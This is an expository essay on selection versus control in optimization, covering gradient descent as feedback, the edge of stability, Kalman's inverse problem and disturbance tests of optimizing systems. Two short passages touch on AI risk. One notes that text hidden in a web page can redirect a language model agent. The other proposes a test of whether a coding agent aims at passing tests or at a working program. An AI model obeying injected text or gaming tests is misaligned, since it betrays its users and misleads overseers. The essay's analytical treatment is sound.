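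This makes selection look like the outer loop and control like the inner one. Ngo suggests there may be another control process outside both, in which people choose plans that preserve their sense of who they are. A reply to the post disputes the student example, because the student will have only one career and cannot try the others first. A dancer who performs six dances so a coach can choose the best is doing something closer to selection.

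Another reply offers decision transformers as a working example. These models are trained on recordings of behaviour, such as people playing video games. Someone specifies a result, such as a win, and the model predicts what a player who got that result would do next. The model acts as a fairly good agent without a utility function. But the action it predicts isn't always the one most likely to produce the result, so a system can represent a goal and still steer toward it poorly. Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and admits to not knowing exactly what a world model is. The proposal is useful here mainly as a warning that a system can pursue something consistently without scoring the alternatives.

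### Generating and testing under a budget

Many AI systems improve prompts, programs or plans by generating candidates, testing them and revising the best ones until a budget runs out. They resemble pure selection in that only the candidate they return matters, but some options are out of their reach. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) defines a system's reachable region as all the candidates it has some chance of visiting within its budget. The region depends on how the system generates and revises candidates, its tools and memory, and where it starts.

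There are then three different "best" candidates: the best one the system visited, the best one it could have reached, and the best one that exists. If C is the cost and lower is better, the shortfall has two parts:

C(visited) − C(existing) = [C(visited) − C(reachable)] + [C(reachable) − C(existing)]

Better search within the region reduces the part in the first bracket. The other part shrinks only if the region changes, such as when the system gets a new tool or a different starting point.

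Shu tested seven search policies on 270 artificial problems, each with 101 candidates and a known best answer, with a budget of 45 per run. A policy that made only local improvements found the best answer in about 21% of runs, with an average shortfall of 3.19. Random sampling from the same starting region had nearly the same shortfall, 3.21, so the shortfall came mainly from the limited region rather than from how the policy searched it. A policy that jumped elsewhere whenever it got stuck found the best answer in 93% of runs.

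These results are weak evidence about how often jumping helps in realistic problems. Most of the artificial problems placed the best answer outside the starting region, which favors jumping. The space was also tiny, with only 101 candidates. Forty-five random draws would include the best one about 36% of the time, close to the 37% Shu measured for random sampling of the whole space. With a million candidates, the chance would be about 0.005%.

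Shu also derives when a jump is worth making. If a good jump gains 10, a bad one loses 4 and checking takes away 1, the signal that triggers the jump must be right more than (4 + 1) / (10 + 4), or about 36%, of the time. Deciding whether to jump is a control decision because the system can't recover the budget it has already used. So when a system generates and tests candidates, choosing what to return is selection, and deciding how to use its budget is control.

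### Applying the distinction

The criteria give mixed answers for many real systems, so it is more useful to record each answer than to force a single label.

| System | What counts | Do earlier choices change later possibilities? | Where it compares options | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature throughout | Yes, through the room's temperature | Nowhere | Control |
| Gradient descent in training | The final parameters | Any setting remains possible, but each step starts from the last | On training data | Selection |
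| Evolution | Survival in every generation | Yes | In the world | Selection, but online |
| Chess program | Every move | Yes in the game, no in the search | In a model of the game | Control with search inside |
| Model predictive controller | Every action | Yes | In a model of the machine or process | Control with search inside |
| Recommender | Every item shown | Yes, if items affect what users do next | Among predicted responses | Selection for each page, control over months |
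| Language model agent | Every action it can't undo | Yes | In drafts and tests, if anywhere | Control, sometimes with search |
| Generate-and-test system | The returned candidate | Yes, through the budget and the region it can reach | In tests of each candidate | Selection, with control of the budget |

A recommender scores thousands of videos and shows a few with high predicted scores, which is selection. But the user then watches them, and what they watch can affect what they look for tomorrow or whether they come back. Showing an unfamiliar video also takes a slot that could have gone to one with a known record, as in the bandit problem. Effects on users can build up over months even if no part of the recommender plans that far ahead, and someone who examines only the ranking step will miss them. A comment on Demski's essay applies the distinction to the videos themselves, contrasting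 television companies in the 1990s, which put great effort into steering a few productions, with YouTube, which can choose among thousands of finished videos using viewers' reactions.

Whether a language model agent is searching or correcting from feedback depends partly on what its developers allow it to undo. A coding agent working on a copy of a program can test three repairs and discard two of them. If the same agent edits the live program, the first bad repair affects users. Sending an email is also a control problem, even if the agent compares many drafts first, because it can't unsend the email and the reply will change what it can do next. Classifying an agent therefore requires its list of permissions as well as a description of the model.

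## Writing an optimizer as a feedback loop and a controller as an optimizer

The same equation can describe a search for a minimum and a controller that corrects an error. Engineers can therefore use control theory to work out when a training algorithm will become unstable, and they can often find an objective that a simple controller minimizes. For simple systems, either description can be translated exactly into the other. But this translation gives no evidence about whether anything inside the system compares options.

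### Gradient descent as a loop

Gradient descent updates its current estimate x by the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − η × f′(x(t))

where f′ is the slope of the objective function and η is the learning rate, or step size. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, read this as a feedback loop. The controlled variable is the slope and its set-point is zero. The measured slope is therefore the error, and η is the gain.

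The corrections accumulate, so the current estimate equals the starting point minus η times the sum of all the slopes so far. Engineers call this integral control. Unlike the cruise control described earlier, which always ran slightly below its target, an integral controller can reach the target exactly. When the error reaches zero, it stops changing the throttle but leaves it open. Gradient descent needs this property because x has to stay at the minimum, wherever that is, once the slope is zero.

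Take f(x) = 5x². Its slope is 10x and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 10. The update becomes x(t+1) = (1 − 10η) × x(t), so each step multiplies the error by a fixed number:

| Step size η | Multiplier | x, starting from 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Converges |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Converges in one step |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | Overshoots but converges |
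| 0.20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Bounces forever |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | Diverges |

For curvature a and step size η, the multiplier is 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only if this lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive step size means η < 2/a.

With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction, and the highest curvature limits the learning rate. In the valley described earlier, gradient descent stopped converging at a learning rate of 0.5 because the curvature across the valley is 4, and 2/4 = 0.5.

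Which part of the loop to call the controller is partly a matter of choice. Hu and Lessard treat the slope as the plant, the engineering term for the thing under control, and the algorithm as the controller. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *A Backstepping Framework for Unconstrained Accelerated Optimization Algorithms*, describe the reverse, with the running estimate as the plant and the slope calculation as the controller. Both descriptions give the same equation, so the algorithm behaves the same way under either.

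The loop drives the slope of f to zero, but people want a low value of f. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (Moalemi and Forbes, 2026) uses f(x) = x²/(x² + 1) to show that a small slope can occur far from the minimum. The function's only minimum is at x = 0, but it flattens out far from there. At x = 100 the slope is about 0.000002, so the error signal is almost zero even though f is close to its upper limit of 1.

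### Momentum and delay

Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. In the version called the heavy-ball method, the rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − η × f′(x(t)) + β × (x(t) − x(t−1))

Hu and Lessard show that momentum acts as a filter on the error signal. It multiplies the effect of a steady slope by 1/(1 − β), and the effect of a slope that changes sign at every step by 1/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, these factors are 10 and about 0.53. Momentum therefore speeds up progress along a long, gentle slope and reduces bouncing across a narrow valley.

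On a quadratic function, the cancelling in heavy-ball momentum also raises the largest stable step size from 2/a to 2(1 + β)/a. For f(x) = 5x² and β = 0.9, the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.38, so the step size of 0.21 that diverged before now converges. Nesterov momentum, a variant that measures the slope slightly ahead of the current point, instead lowers the limit to about 0.136.

Momentum helps most when curvatures differ widely. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, well-tuned gradient descent needs about 345 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold, and the well-tuned heavy-ball method about 35. *Tannenbaum's Gain-Margin Optimization Meets Polyak's Heavy-Ball Algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this speed from a problem in control theory. The curvature acts as an uncertain gain inside the loop, and the goal is a controller that tolerates the widest possible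 range of gains. For quadratic functions, solving that problem gives the fastest heavy-ball method. Wu and colleagues also prove that varying the settings in a repeating cycle cannot make this method faster.

The heavy-ball method gains this speed by giving up robustness. It can fail to converge on functions that are convex but not quadratic. Moalemi and Forbes give step sizes that guarantee convergence on a broad class of functions with a single minimum. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to converge for step sizes up to 2/L, the same limit as on a quadratic, where L bounds how fast the slope can grow with distance from the minimum. With β = 0.9, the heavy-ball guarantee covers step sizes only up to about 0.01/L, compared with 3.8/L on a quadratic. Larger steps often still work in practice.

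Delay lowers the largest stable step size. Slopes can arrive late when several machines compute them in parallel and the parameters have moved by the time a result comes back. If each update to f(x) = 5x² uses the slope from one step earlier, the rule is x(t+1) = x(t) − 10η × x(t−1), and the largest stable step size falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A step size of 0.15, which converges without the delay, now gives 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63, and the oscillations keep growing. With a delay of ten steps, the limit is about 0.015. The remedy is a smaller step size, just as a heating loop with a slow radiator needs a lower gain. A short delay need not hurt performance much if the step size allows for it. Chen and Hazan (2023), in *A Nonstochastic Control Approach to Optimization*, cite results showing that slopes one step old worsen performance by only a constant factor under mild conditions.

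### The edge of stability

The curvature of a neural network's loss changes as its parameters change, so a step size η that is safe at the start of training may later become too large. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by gradient descent, using the whole dataset for every step, and measured the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η.

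By the calculation above, training should diverge soon after the sharpness passes 2/η. Instead, the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above that value. The loss rose on some steps but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven kinds of network trained on small images and in a transformer trained on text.

In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200 and the parameters began to bounce along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as in the quadratic example. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, then started falling again without any change to the settings.

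In another run, the researchers trained a network with η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then raised the limit to 300 by cutting η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise immediately and levelled off when it reached the new limit. In control terms, the sharpness is a controlled variable with a set-point of 2/η. A training run can therefore regulate the sharpness while minimizing the loss, even though nobody designed a controller for the sharpness and it does not appear in the loss.

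Staying well below the edge is possible but slow. For VGG, a standard image-recognition network, Cohen and colleagues calculated that the sharpness would climb from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the steps were vanishingly small. To stay stable throughout, training would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

### Why training does not diverge

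Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, identified what pushes the sharpness back down. A made-up loss with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − αs

Here x is the position across a valley and s is the valley's curvature, which gradient descent can also change. The small positive number α makes a sharper valley slightly better, which stands in for the tendency of real networks to sharpen. Applying gradient descent to both parameters gives

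x(t+1) = (1 − ηs(t)) × x(t)

s(t+1) = s(t) + η × (α − x(t)²/2)

While x is close to zero, s rises by about ηα per step. Once s exceeds 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. This bouncing lowers s whichever side of the valley x is on, because x² is positive on both sides. When the distance from the centre exceeds √(2α), which is 0.2 for α = 0.02, this effect outweighs the rise of ηα per step and s begins to fall. Once s drops below 2/η, the bouncing dies away and s starts to rise again.

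The usual quadratic approximation doesn't capture this because it treats the curvature as constant. Damian and colleagues added the next term, which describes how the curvature changes, and obtained nearly the same pair of equations for a general loss. They note that the equations correspond to a classic predator-prey model, with curvature as the prey and bouncing as the predator. High curvature makes the bouncing grow, and the bouncing then reduces the curvature.

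They also showed that the process closely follows the path of an algorithm that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The feedback loop therefore limits sharpness much as an explicit constraint would, even though none was specified. Their proof assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time, but real training can have several.

Later work has made the account more precise. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the bouncing and derives an equation for the smoothed path, allowing for several unstable directions. The loss along this path falls steadily even when the measured loss jumps up, and the equation accurately predicts the smoothed loss curves of real networks. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) instead tracks the centre of the bouncing, its direction and its size, which grows exponentially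 when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks exponentially when it is below. This model also reproduces the first overshoot, when the sharpness passes the limit and then swings around it. It predicts that the correction begins sooner if some bouncing is already present, which suggests a way to reduce the early spikes in the loss.

The correction towards lower curvature can affect some training examples more than others, and it may raise the loss on one while lowering it on another. According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), the effect on an example depends on how closely the gradient of its loss aligns with the gradient of the sharpness, and on how long its loss gradient stays large during training.

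### How far the effect extends

Nearly all commercial training estimates the slope from a random batch of data and uses optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter. Cohen and colleagues warned in 2021 that their precise result did not hold for random batches, where the sharpness need not settle at a predictable value.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore used a different test. They took a checkpoint, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, and corrected for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because training on the approximation diverges along those at any learning rate. Then they simulated training at learning rates slightly below and above the real one. A run is at the edge if a small increase in the learning rate makes the simulation diverge. In one example, the simulation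 stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

Across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs, Cai and colleagues found that the edge is common but not universal. It disappeared when the batches were too small or when the learning rate dropped far enough, as it usually does late in training. After a moderate drop, the stability limit could fall to the new learning rate, returning the run to the edge. After a large drop, the run did not return to the edge before training ended. When the peak learning rate was as high as 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only a tenth of the learning rate in use, and the final loss was worse. Like an engineered controller, self-stabilization therefore works only within a limited range. The largest model had 787 million parameters, so the results are weaker evidence about much larger commercial models.

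Even with full batches, 2/η is only an approximate set-point. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small network with 13 optimizers and found that the ratio of the observed level to the predicted one ranged from 0.79 to 21. The highest ratio came from AdaGrad, which shrinks each parameter's steps according to its past slopes. For plain gradient descent, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased. Lee and Lee attribute these mismatches to the formula's use of the curvature in the sharpest direction, along which an optimizer may barely move. When they measured the curvature along the steps each optimizer took, most of the differences between optimizers disappeared.

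The choice of optimizer also matters less away from the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten optimizers on one image dataset, after adjusting their learning rates for the extra gain that momentum adds. At low and middle learning rates, the optimizers had almost the same loss and sharpness curves, which separated only near the edge. At the lowest learning rates, sharpness ended below its starting value, so a network does not always sharpen until it reaches the edge.

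### Optimizing a plant while it runs

The loops in the examples so far exist only inside a computer, but feedback-based optimization puts a physical system in the loop. Engineers normally solve an optimization problem using a model of the system and then apply the answer. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative in which the algorithm takes a small step, the system responds, and the algorithm uses the measured response to choose its next step.

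Suppose a heater warms a tank by u degrees, and the owner would like the tank to be 10 degrees above its surroundings but also wants to save fuel. If y is the actual difference in temperature, the cost might be u² + (y − 10)². An engineer who assumes that y = u gets the lowest cost at u = 5. But the sun adds 3 degrees, so y is really 8 and the cost is 29. A feedback-based optimizer repeatedly applies

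new u = u − ε × [2u + 2(y − 10)]

using the measured y, where ε is the gain. It settles at u = 3.5 and y = 6.5, for a cost of 24.5, which is the true minimum. The controller needs to know how much y changes when u changes, but it doesn't need to know about the sun.

The controller settles at 6.5 degrees with the sun and would settle at 5 degrees without it. Nobody chose 6.5 degrees as a set-point. A thermostat would hold the same temperature in both cases.

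Hauswirth and colleagues propose using this method to run power grids. Operators usually schedule generators in advance, using demand forecasts and equations for how power flows through every line. A feedback-based controller would measure voltages and currents and continually adjust the generators to reduce cost without exceeding what the lines can carry. The grid itself satisfies the flow equations, so the controller would not have to solve them. If a line failed, the measurements would change and the controller would adjust the generators in response.

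Stability again depends on the gain, because a physical system takes time to respond. Hauswirth and colleagues simulate an optimizer controlling a plant that oscillates before it settles. The objective has two equally good minima, at y = 1 and y = −1. From the same starting point, the system reaches either minimum or diverges, depending on the gain ε. An algorithm that reliably finds a nearby minimum on a computer can therefore fail when it controls a physical system.

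### A controller as an optimizer

The translation in the other direction starts with a controller. Suppose x is the number of litres by which a tank is over its proper level, with negative numbers meaning that it is under. Each minute, a controller adds u litres, or removes them if u is negative:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The operator wants small errors but also small corrections, so the cost for each minute is x² + u², and the goal is to minimize the sum of these costs over all future minutes. Engineers call this linear-quadratic control because the system is linear and the cost is quadratic.

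Doubling x doubles the best corrections and quadruples every term in the cost, so the lowest possible total starting from x must be Px² for some number P. That total is the cost of this minute plus the lowest possible total from wherever the tank ends up:

Px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = −[P/(1 + P)] × x. Putting this back into the equation gives P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is P = 1.618, the golden ratio. The best rule is therefore

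u = −0.618x

If the volume starts 10 litres over, the errors are 10, 3.82, 1.46, 0.56 and so on, and the total cost is 161.8. Halving the error each minute has a total cost of 166.7, and removing it all at once has a total cost of 200.

The finished controller only multiplies a reading by −0.618. The designer did the minimizing beforehand, so the controller stores no objective function and compares no alternatives. It therefore isn't an optimizer in Hubinger's sense, even though its behavior is optimal.

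### Kalman's question

Rudolf Kalman, one of the founders of modern control theory, reversed the problem in a 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He asked whether a given feedback rule is the best rule for some cost function.

For the tank, let the cost per minute be qx² + ru², where q and r are positive numbers that set the importance of errors and corrections. The same derivation shows that the rule u = −kx is optimal when

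q/r = k²/(1 − k)

A gain of 0.618 gives a ratio of 1, as expected. A gain of 0.5 gives 0.5, so that controller is optimal for a cost function that weights corrections twice as heavily as errors. A gain of 0.9 gives 8.1. Every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for some cost function of this form.

Gains between 1 and 2 also bring the tank to its proper level, since each minute multiplies the error by 1 − k. But the formula gives them a negative ratio, so they don't minimize any cost of this form. For example, if the tank is 10 litres over, a gain of 1.5 removes 15 litres and leaves it 5 under, while a gain of 0.5 removes 5 and leaves it 5 over. The errors remain equal in size every minute after that, but the gain of 1.5 always makes larger corrections, so no cost that penalizes corrections could favour it.

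Kalman's general answer covered systems that run continuously and have one input. Roughly, a stabilizing rule is optimal for some quadratic cost if the feedback never amplifies a disturbance, however slowly or quickly it changes. The exact condition is different for systems that act in steps, like the tank. In both cases, a rule can stabilize the system without being optimal for any quadratic cost.

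Gradient descent on f(x) = 5x² has the same form as the tank controller, with k = 10η. At a step size of 0.05, k is 0.5, so gradient descent is the optimal controller for a cost of x² + 2u². Nobody chose that cost, and it is different from the objective function f. At a step size of 0.15, k is 1.5, and gradient descent still finds the minimum of f, but it is not the optimal controller for any cost of this kind. Near the edge of stability, the gain along the sharpest direction is about 2, which is also outside the range of gains that are optimal for such a cost.

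### What the equivalence licenses

When a controller is optimal for a known cost, that cost is a useful summary of its behaviour. An engineer can adjust q and r, which have a plain meaning, and calculate the gain from them. The engineer can also prove that no other rule would achieve a lower cost on that system.

But the cost is never unique. Multiplying q and r by 100 leaves the rule unchanged, so we can infer only their ratio from behaviour. Kalman's question also becomes trivial if any form of cost is allowed. The rule u = −3x doubles the error every minute, yet it minimizes (u + 3x)², a cost that penalizes any departure from the rule. Saying that a system minimizes some cost therefore tells us nothing about it unless we restrict the possible costs. The same problem arises when people try to infer goals from behaviour.

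The equivalence also holds only for the system in the derivation. Suppose the tank's valve wears out, so that each correction has half its intended effect. The best gain for the original cost of x² + u² is now 0.78. A controller that recomputes its rule from the cost and an updated model would switch to 0.78, while one with a fixed gain of 0.618 would not change. Before the valve wore out, an observer could not have distinguished the two controllers by their corrections.

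Chen and colleagues found a further limit in backstepping, a method they use to design optimization algorithms. The designer first chooses how fast the estimate should move at each point, then designs a controller that makes the actual speed match. The controller minimizes a cost function that measures how well it follows the chosen speeds, so it could be optimal even if those speeds were poor choices. To show that the whole algorithm is optimal, the designer must also choose the speeds by solving an optimization problem.

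### From optimal control to reinforcement learning

The equation for Px² is a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s. It breaks a long series of decisions into one decision now and the best possible total afterwards. Solving it for the tank required knowing that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Reinforcement learning grew partly out of attempts to solve Bellman equations from experience, without knowing in advance how actions change the state.

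One way is to estimate the total cost of making a particular correction now and the best corrections from then on. For the tank, this function is

Q(x, u) = 2.618x² + 3.236xu + 2.618u²

A learner that knows Q can choose the u that makes it smallest, which is again −0.618x, without knowing how the tank works. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q by trial. After each correction, the learner observes the cost and the new level x′, and moves its estimate of Q(x, u) towards

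observed cost + minimum over u′ of Q(x′, u′)

The learner also has to vary its corrections. If it always used u = −0.5x, then Q(x, u) would be a single multiple of x² in all its data, and it could not work out the three coefficients. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs exploration. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the three coefficients, and the learner is usually no longer guaranteed to find the best rule.

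Policy-gradient methods can adjust the rule directly, without using Q. For the tank, they change the gain slightly in whichever direction lowers the total cost, which moves it from 0.5 towards the derived value of 0.618.

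## Disturbing a system to see whether it returns to a target

A tank controller with a fixed gain and one that recalculates its gain make the same corrections until the valve wears out. A disturbance can reveal differences like this that don't show in normal operation. It can also help to answer a more basic question, which is whether a system is heading for anything at all. The test has five steps:

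1. Choose the state space, meaning the quantities that can vary and their possible values.
2. Propose a target, which should be a small part of that space.
3. Predict what a push would do if nothing corrected it, then push the system.
4. Watch for long enough to see whether the system comes back, and compare the result with the prediction.
5. Vary the size, direction and duration of the push, and the part of the system it affects.

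The prediction matters because a variable can stay the same without any correction. A boulder doesn't move when somebody leans on it, but nothing is correcting its position.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Under Flint's definition, a system is optimizing if it still heads for its target states after being disturbed. The starting states from which it does so are its basin of attraction, which must be larger than the set of targets. The system includes both the optimizer and what it acts on. Yudkowsky instead measures optimization in bits, by how improbable the final state is.

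One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with an estimate of 1 and using gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next step begins to correct the change. Most programs can't correct such changes. Overwriting an important variable in a web server, for example, would probably crash it or produce a wrong page.

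Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, but the basin is smaller than that. With a step size of 0.05, the result depends on the new value:

| Overwritten estimate | Next estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.354, 1.399, 1.411 | Returns to 1.414 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | Settles at −1.414 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Stuck, because the slope is zero |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6 | Diverges |

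Someone who tried only 1.8 might conclude that the program recovers from anything.

A tree also meets the definition. It grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. Cutting off a branch changes its final shape but doesn't stop it growing, so the target is a set of many possible full-grown trees. That set is still tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms. A satellite doesn't meet the definition because a push puts it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't meet it either, because moving one changes where they come to rest.

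Flint does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimizing system because its basin is no larger than its target. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. Flint also excludes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass.

Flint describes optimizing systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. A ball rolling into a valley still reaches the bottom after a nudge, but a wall across its path stops it. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the wall. Because systems differ in robustness, Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree.

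Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized. A robot and the vase it is moving divide clearly. The robot can cope if someone moves the vase, but changing a single bit of its code might disable it. A tree doesn't divide this way. Its DNA may look like the optimizer, but it can't do anything without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects the tree. Flint compares asking which part of such a system is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

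Retargetability is how easily a small change can give a system a new target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it take the vase somewhere else. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells, and no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

### Objections to the definition

Mathematicians use the word "attractor" for a set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Flint acknowledges that this is very close to his own idea. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail accepts that systems with attractors are optimizers, but considers the simple ones boring and agents more interesting. One critic of Flint's essay argued that it leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.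 Bacteria spreading through a population also meet Flint's definition, but preventing a pandemic is a very different problem from making an AI system safe. The disturbance test can detect part of the difference between agents that learn and simpler systems if some of the disturbances change how the environment works, for instance by swapping the effects of two of an agent's tools.

The answer also depends on the state space and the target. Adding a hundred irrelevant variables that reset to zero at every step makes the basin enormous while the target stays the same size, so the system looks like a powerful optimizer. A less artificial example is a satellite in a low orbit, which thin air gradually slows down. It heads for a target if the target is "wreckage on the ground". The billiard balls always end up at rest, and Flint agreed that they qualify if that is the target. Since the definition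 doesn't specify which description to use, a tester should choose the state space, the target and the range of pushes before the test, and report them with the result.

Another objection is that the definition leaves out programs that solve a problem without repeated improvement, such as the one described earlier that minimizes (x − 3)². Flint conceded that these programs optimize in the ordinary sense, but they don't correct errors. If somebody changes a number halfway through Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving linear equations, the answer will be wrong. Flint was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target, and allowed that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them. Failing the disturbance test is therefore not evidence that a system has no objective function.

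An unevenly heated metal bar reaches an even temperature from almost any starting pattern, so it seems to be an optimizing system. Flint answers cases like this by counting arrangements of atoms. Nearly all of them correspond to an even temperature, so the target is almost as large as the basin. But a critic who counts temperature patterns instead will find one target pattern and a vast number of starting patterns.

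Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains why a closed system can't converge from many exact physical states to a few. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states can never become the same state. Optimization can therefore reduce entropy, which is roughly the uncertainty about a system's exact arrangement, only in part of the world. The optimizer has to release heat elsewhere, keep a record of what it changed, or use information it already had. This helps to explain what optimization requires, but it doesn't rule out every case of ordinary cooling as optimization, because a hot bar also loses entropy as it warms the air around it.

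Changing the room's temperature distinguishes the hot bar from a system that regulates its own temperature. If the room warms from 20°C to 25°C, the bar ends up at 25°C. A working refrigerator set to 4°C stays near 4°C by running its compressor for longer.

### Exact definitions in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes two of Flint's measures more precise in a world simple enough to describe completely. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three.

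Let p be a pattern of live cells, C a set of possible surroundings for it, and P the set of grid states that count as success. Krakovna and Kumar call p robust for P within C if, for every c in C, a grid that starts with p in c eventually reaches a state in P. The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more p resembles an optimizing system.

The main example is the eater, a pattern that can absorb gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. If C contains only gliders heading towards the eater, the eater always ends up alone on the grid. A glider, like the satellite, doesn't recover its course if a collision redirects it. The disturbances are part of the starting grid, so nobody has to intervene from outside. For example, a glider that starts far away can hit the pattern hundreds of steps later.

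A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any of those goals while its surroundings stay the same. A glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, is retargetable because rotating it sends them into a different quarter of the grid. A Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer that can be built from Game of Life cells, is also retargetable because changing its input changes the result it reaches.

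Under these definitions, robustness and retargetability may conflict, because if a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in its surroundings may make that change. The Turing machine, for instance, isn't robust to surroundings that alter its input. Language model agents have a similar weakness. A developer can redirect an agent by changing a sentence in its prompt, but a sentence hidden in a web page that it reads can sometimes redirect it too.

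Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty grid as an optimizing system, since certain small groups of cells placed on it die out. They changed their minds because such groups also die out in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would count as an optimizing system. They did not settle how to measure the size of C, of P or of a change to the pattern.

Their post works through examples and doesn't report an experiment. In *Resilient Life* (2020), Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed many self-maintaining Game of Life patterns and found that few could recover, although some structural features helped.

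### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Flint's definition leaves the observer to propose a target. William Powers, a control engineer who applied feedback theory to living things, developed a method for finding one. An article in The Psychologist illustrates his approach with a sugary meal, which it treats as a disturbance to blood glucose, a variable the body controls, rather than a stimulus that causes a response.

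In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the tester guesses which variable a system controls and predicts how a push would change it if the system did nothing. If the push changes the variable as predicted, the guess is probably wrong. If the variable changes much less, the tester checks that the system's own actions are cancelling the push and that the system can sense the variable. Blocking the sensor should make the control fail. The tester also tries similar variables, in case the system holds one of them even steadier against pushes.

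Suppose a driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a windy day. The driver turns the steering wheel in response to each gust, so the car's position in the lane hardly changes. The position is therefore a better guess than the wheel's angle for what the driver is trying to hold steady, even though the driver moves the wheel directly. If that guess is right, the car should start to drift when fog hides the lane markings.

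The thermostat with ovens behind its wall shows why variables that usually match need separate tests. The air in the study and the sensor are usually at the same temperature, so only a disturbance that heats one without the other can show which temperature the thermostat controls. For a coding agent, the two variables might be whether the tests pass and whether the program works. A tester could introduce a fault that no test detects, leave evidence of it in a log that the agent reads, and see whether the agent repairs it.

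### How far a steady push moves a system

A controller may not bring a variable all the way back to its target while a push continues. Let x be the distance from the target. At each step, the controller removes a fraction k of that distance and the push adds d:

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t) + d

The distance x stops changing when kx = d, so it settles at d/k. If k = 0.5, d = 1 and x starts at 0, x takes the values 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The cruise control described earlier ran below its target for the same reason. With no controller, x would reach 100 after 100 steps.

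A tester who watched only this run might conclude that the system's target is 2 units away from its true position. Varying the push prevents this mistake. The variable settles at 4 when d = 2 and returns to 0 when d = 0, so the tester can work out both the true target and the gain. A one-time push of 1 would not reveal the offset, because the distance then halves at each step toward zero.

Adding integral control, described earlier, removes the offset. Let z be the running total of past errors, and let the controller also subtract 0.1z at each step:

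x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5x(t) − 0.1z(t) + 1

z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t)

Starting from zero, the error rises to 1.65 after three steps, falls to 0.23 after ten, then overshoots slightly before settling at zero. By then z has settled at 10, so the integral term removes the 1 unit that the push adds. After three steps, the errors with and without the integral term differ by only 0.1, so the difference could easily go unnoticed in a short test.

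When the pushes are random and average zero, the tester can compare how widely the variable spreads with and without a controller. Without one, the variable's typical distance from the target after 100 steps is 10 times the size of a typical push. With a controller at k = 0.5, that distance stays at about 1.15 times the size of a typical push.

### Language models as controllers

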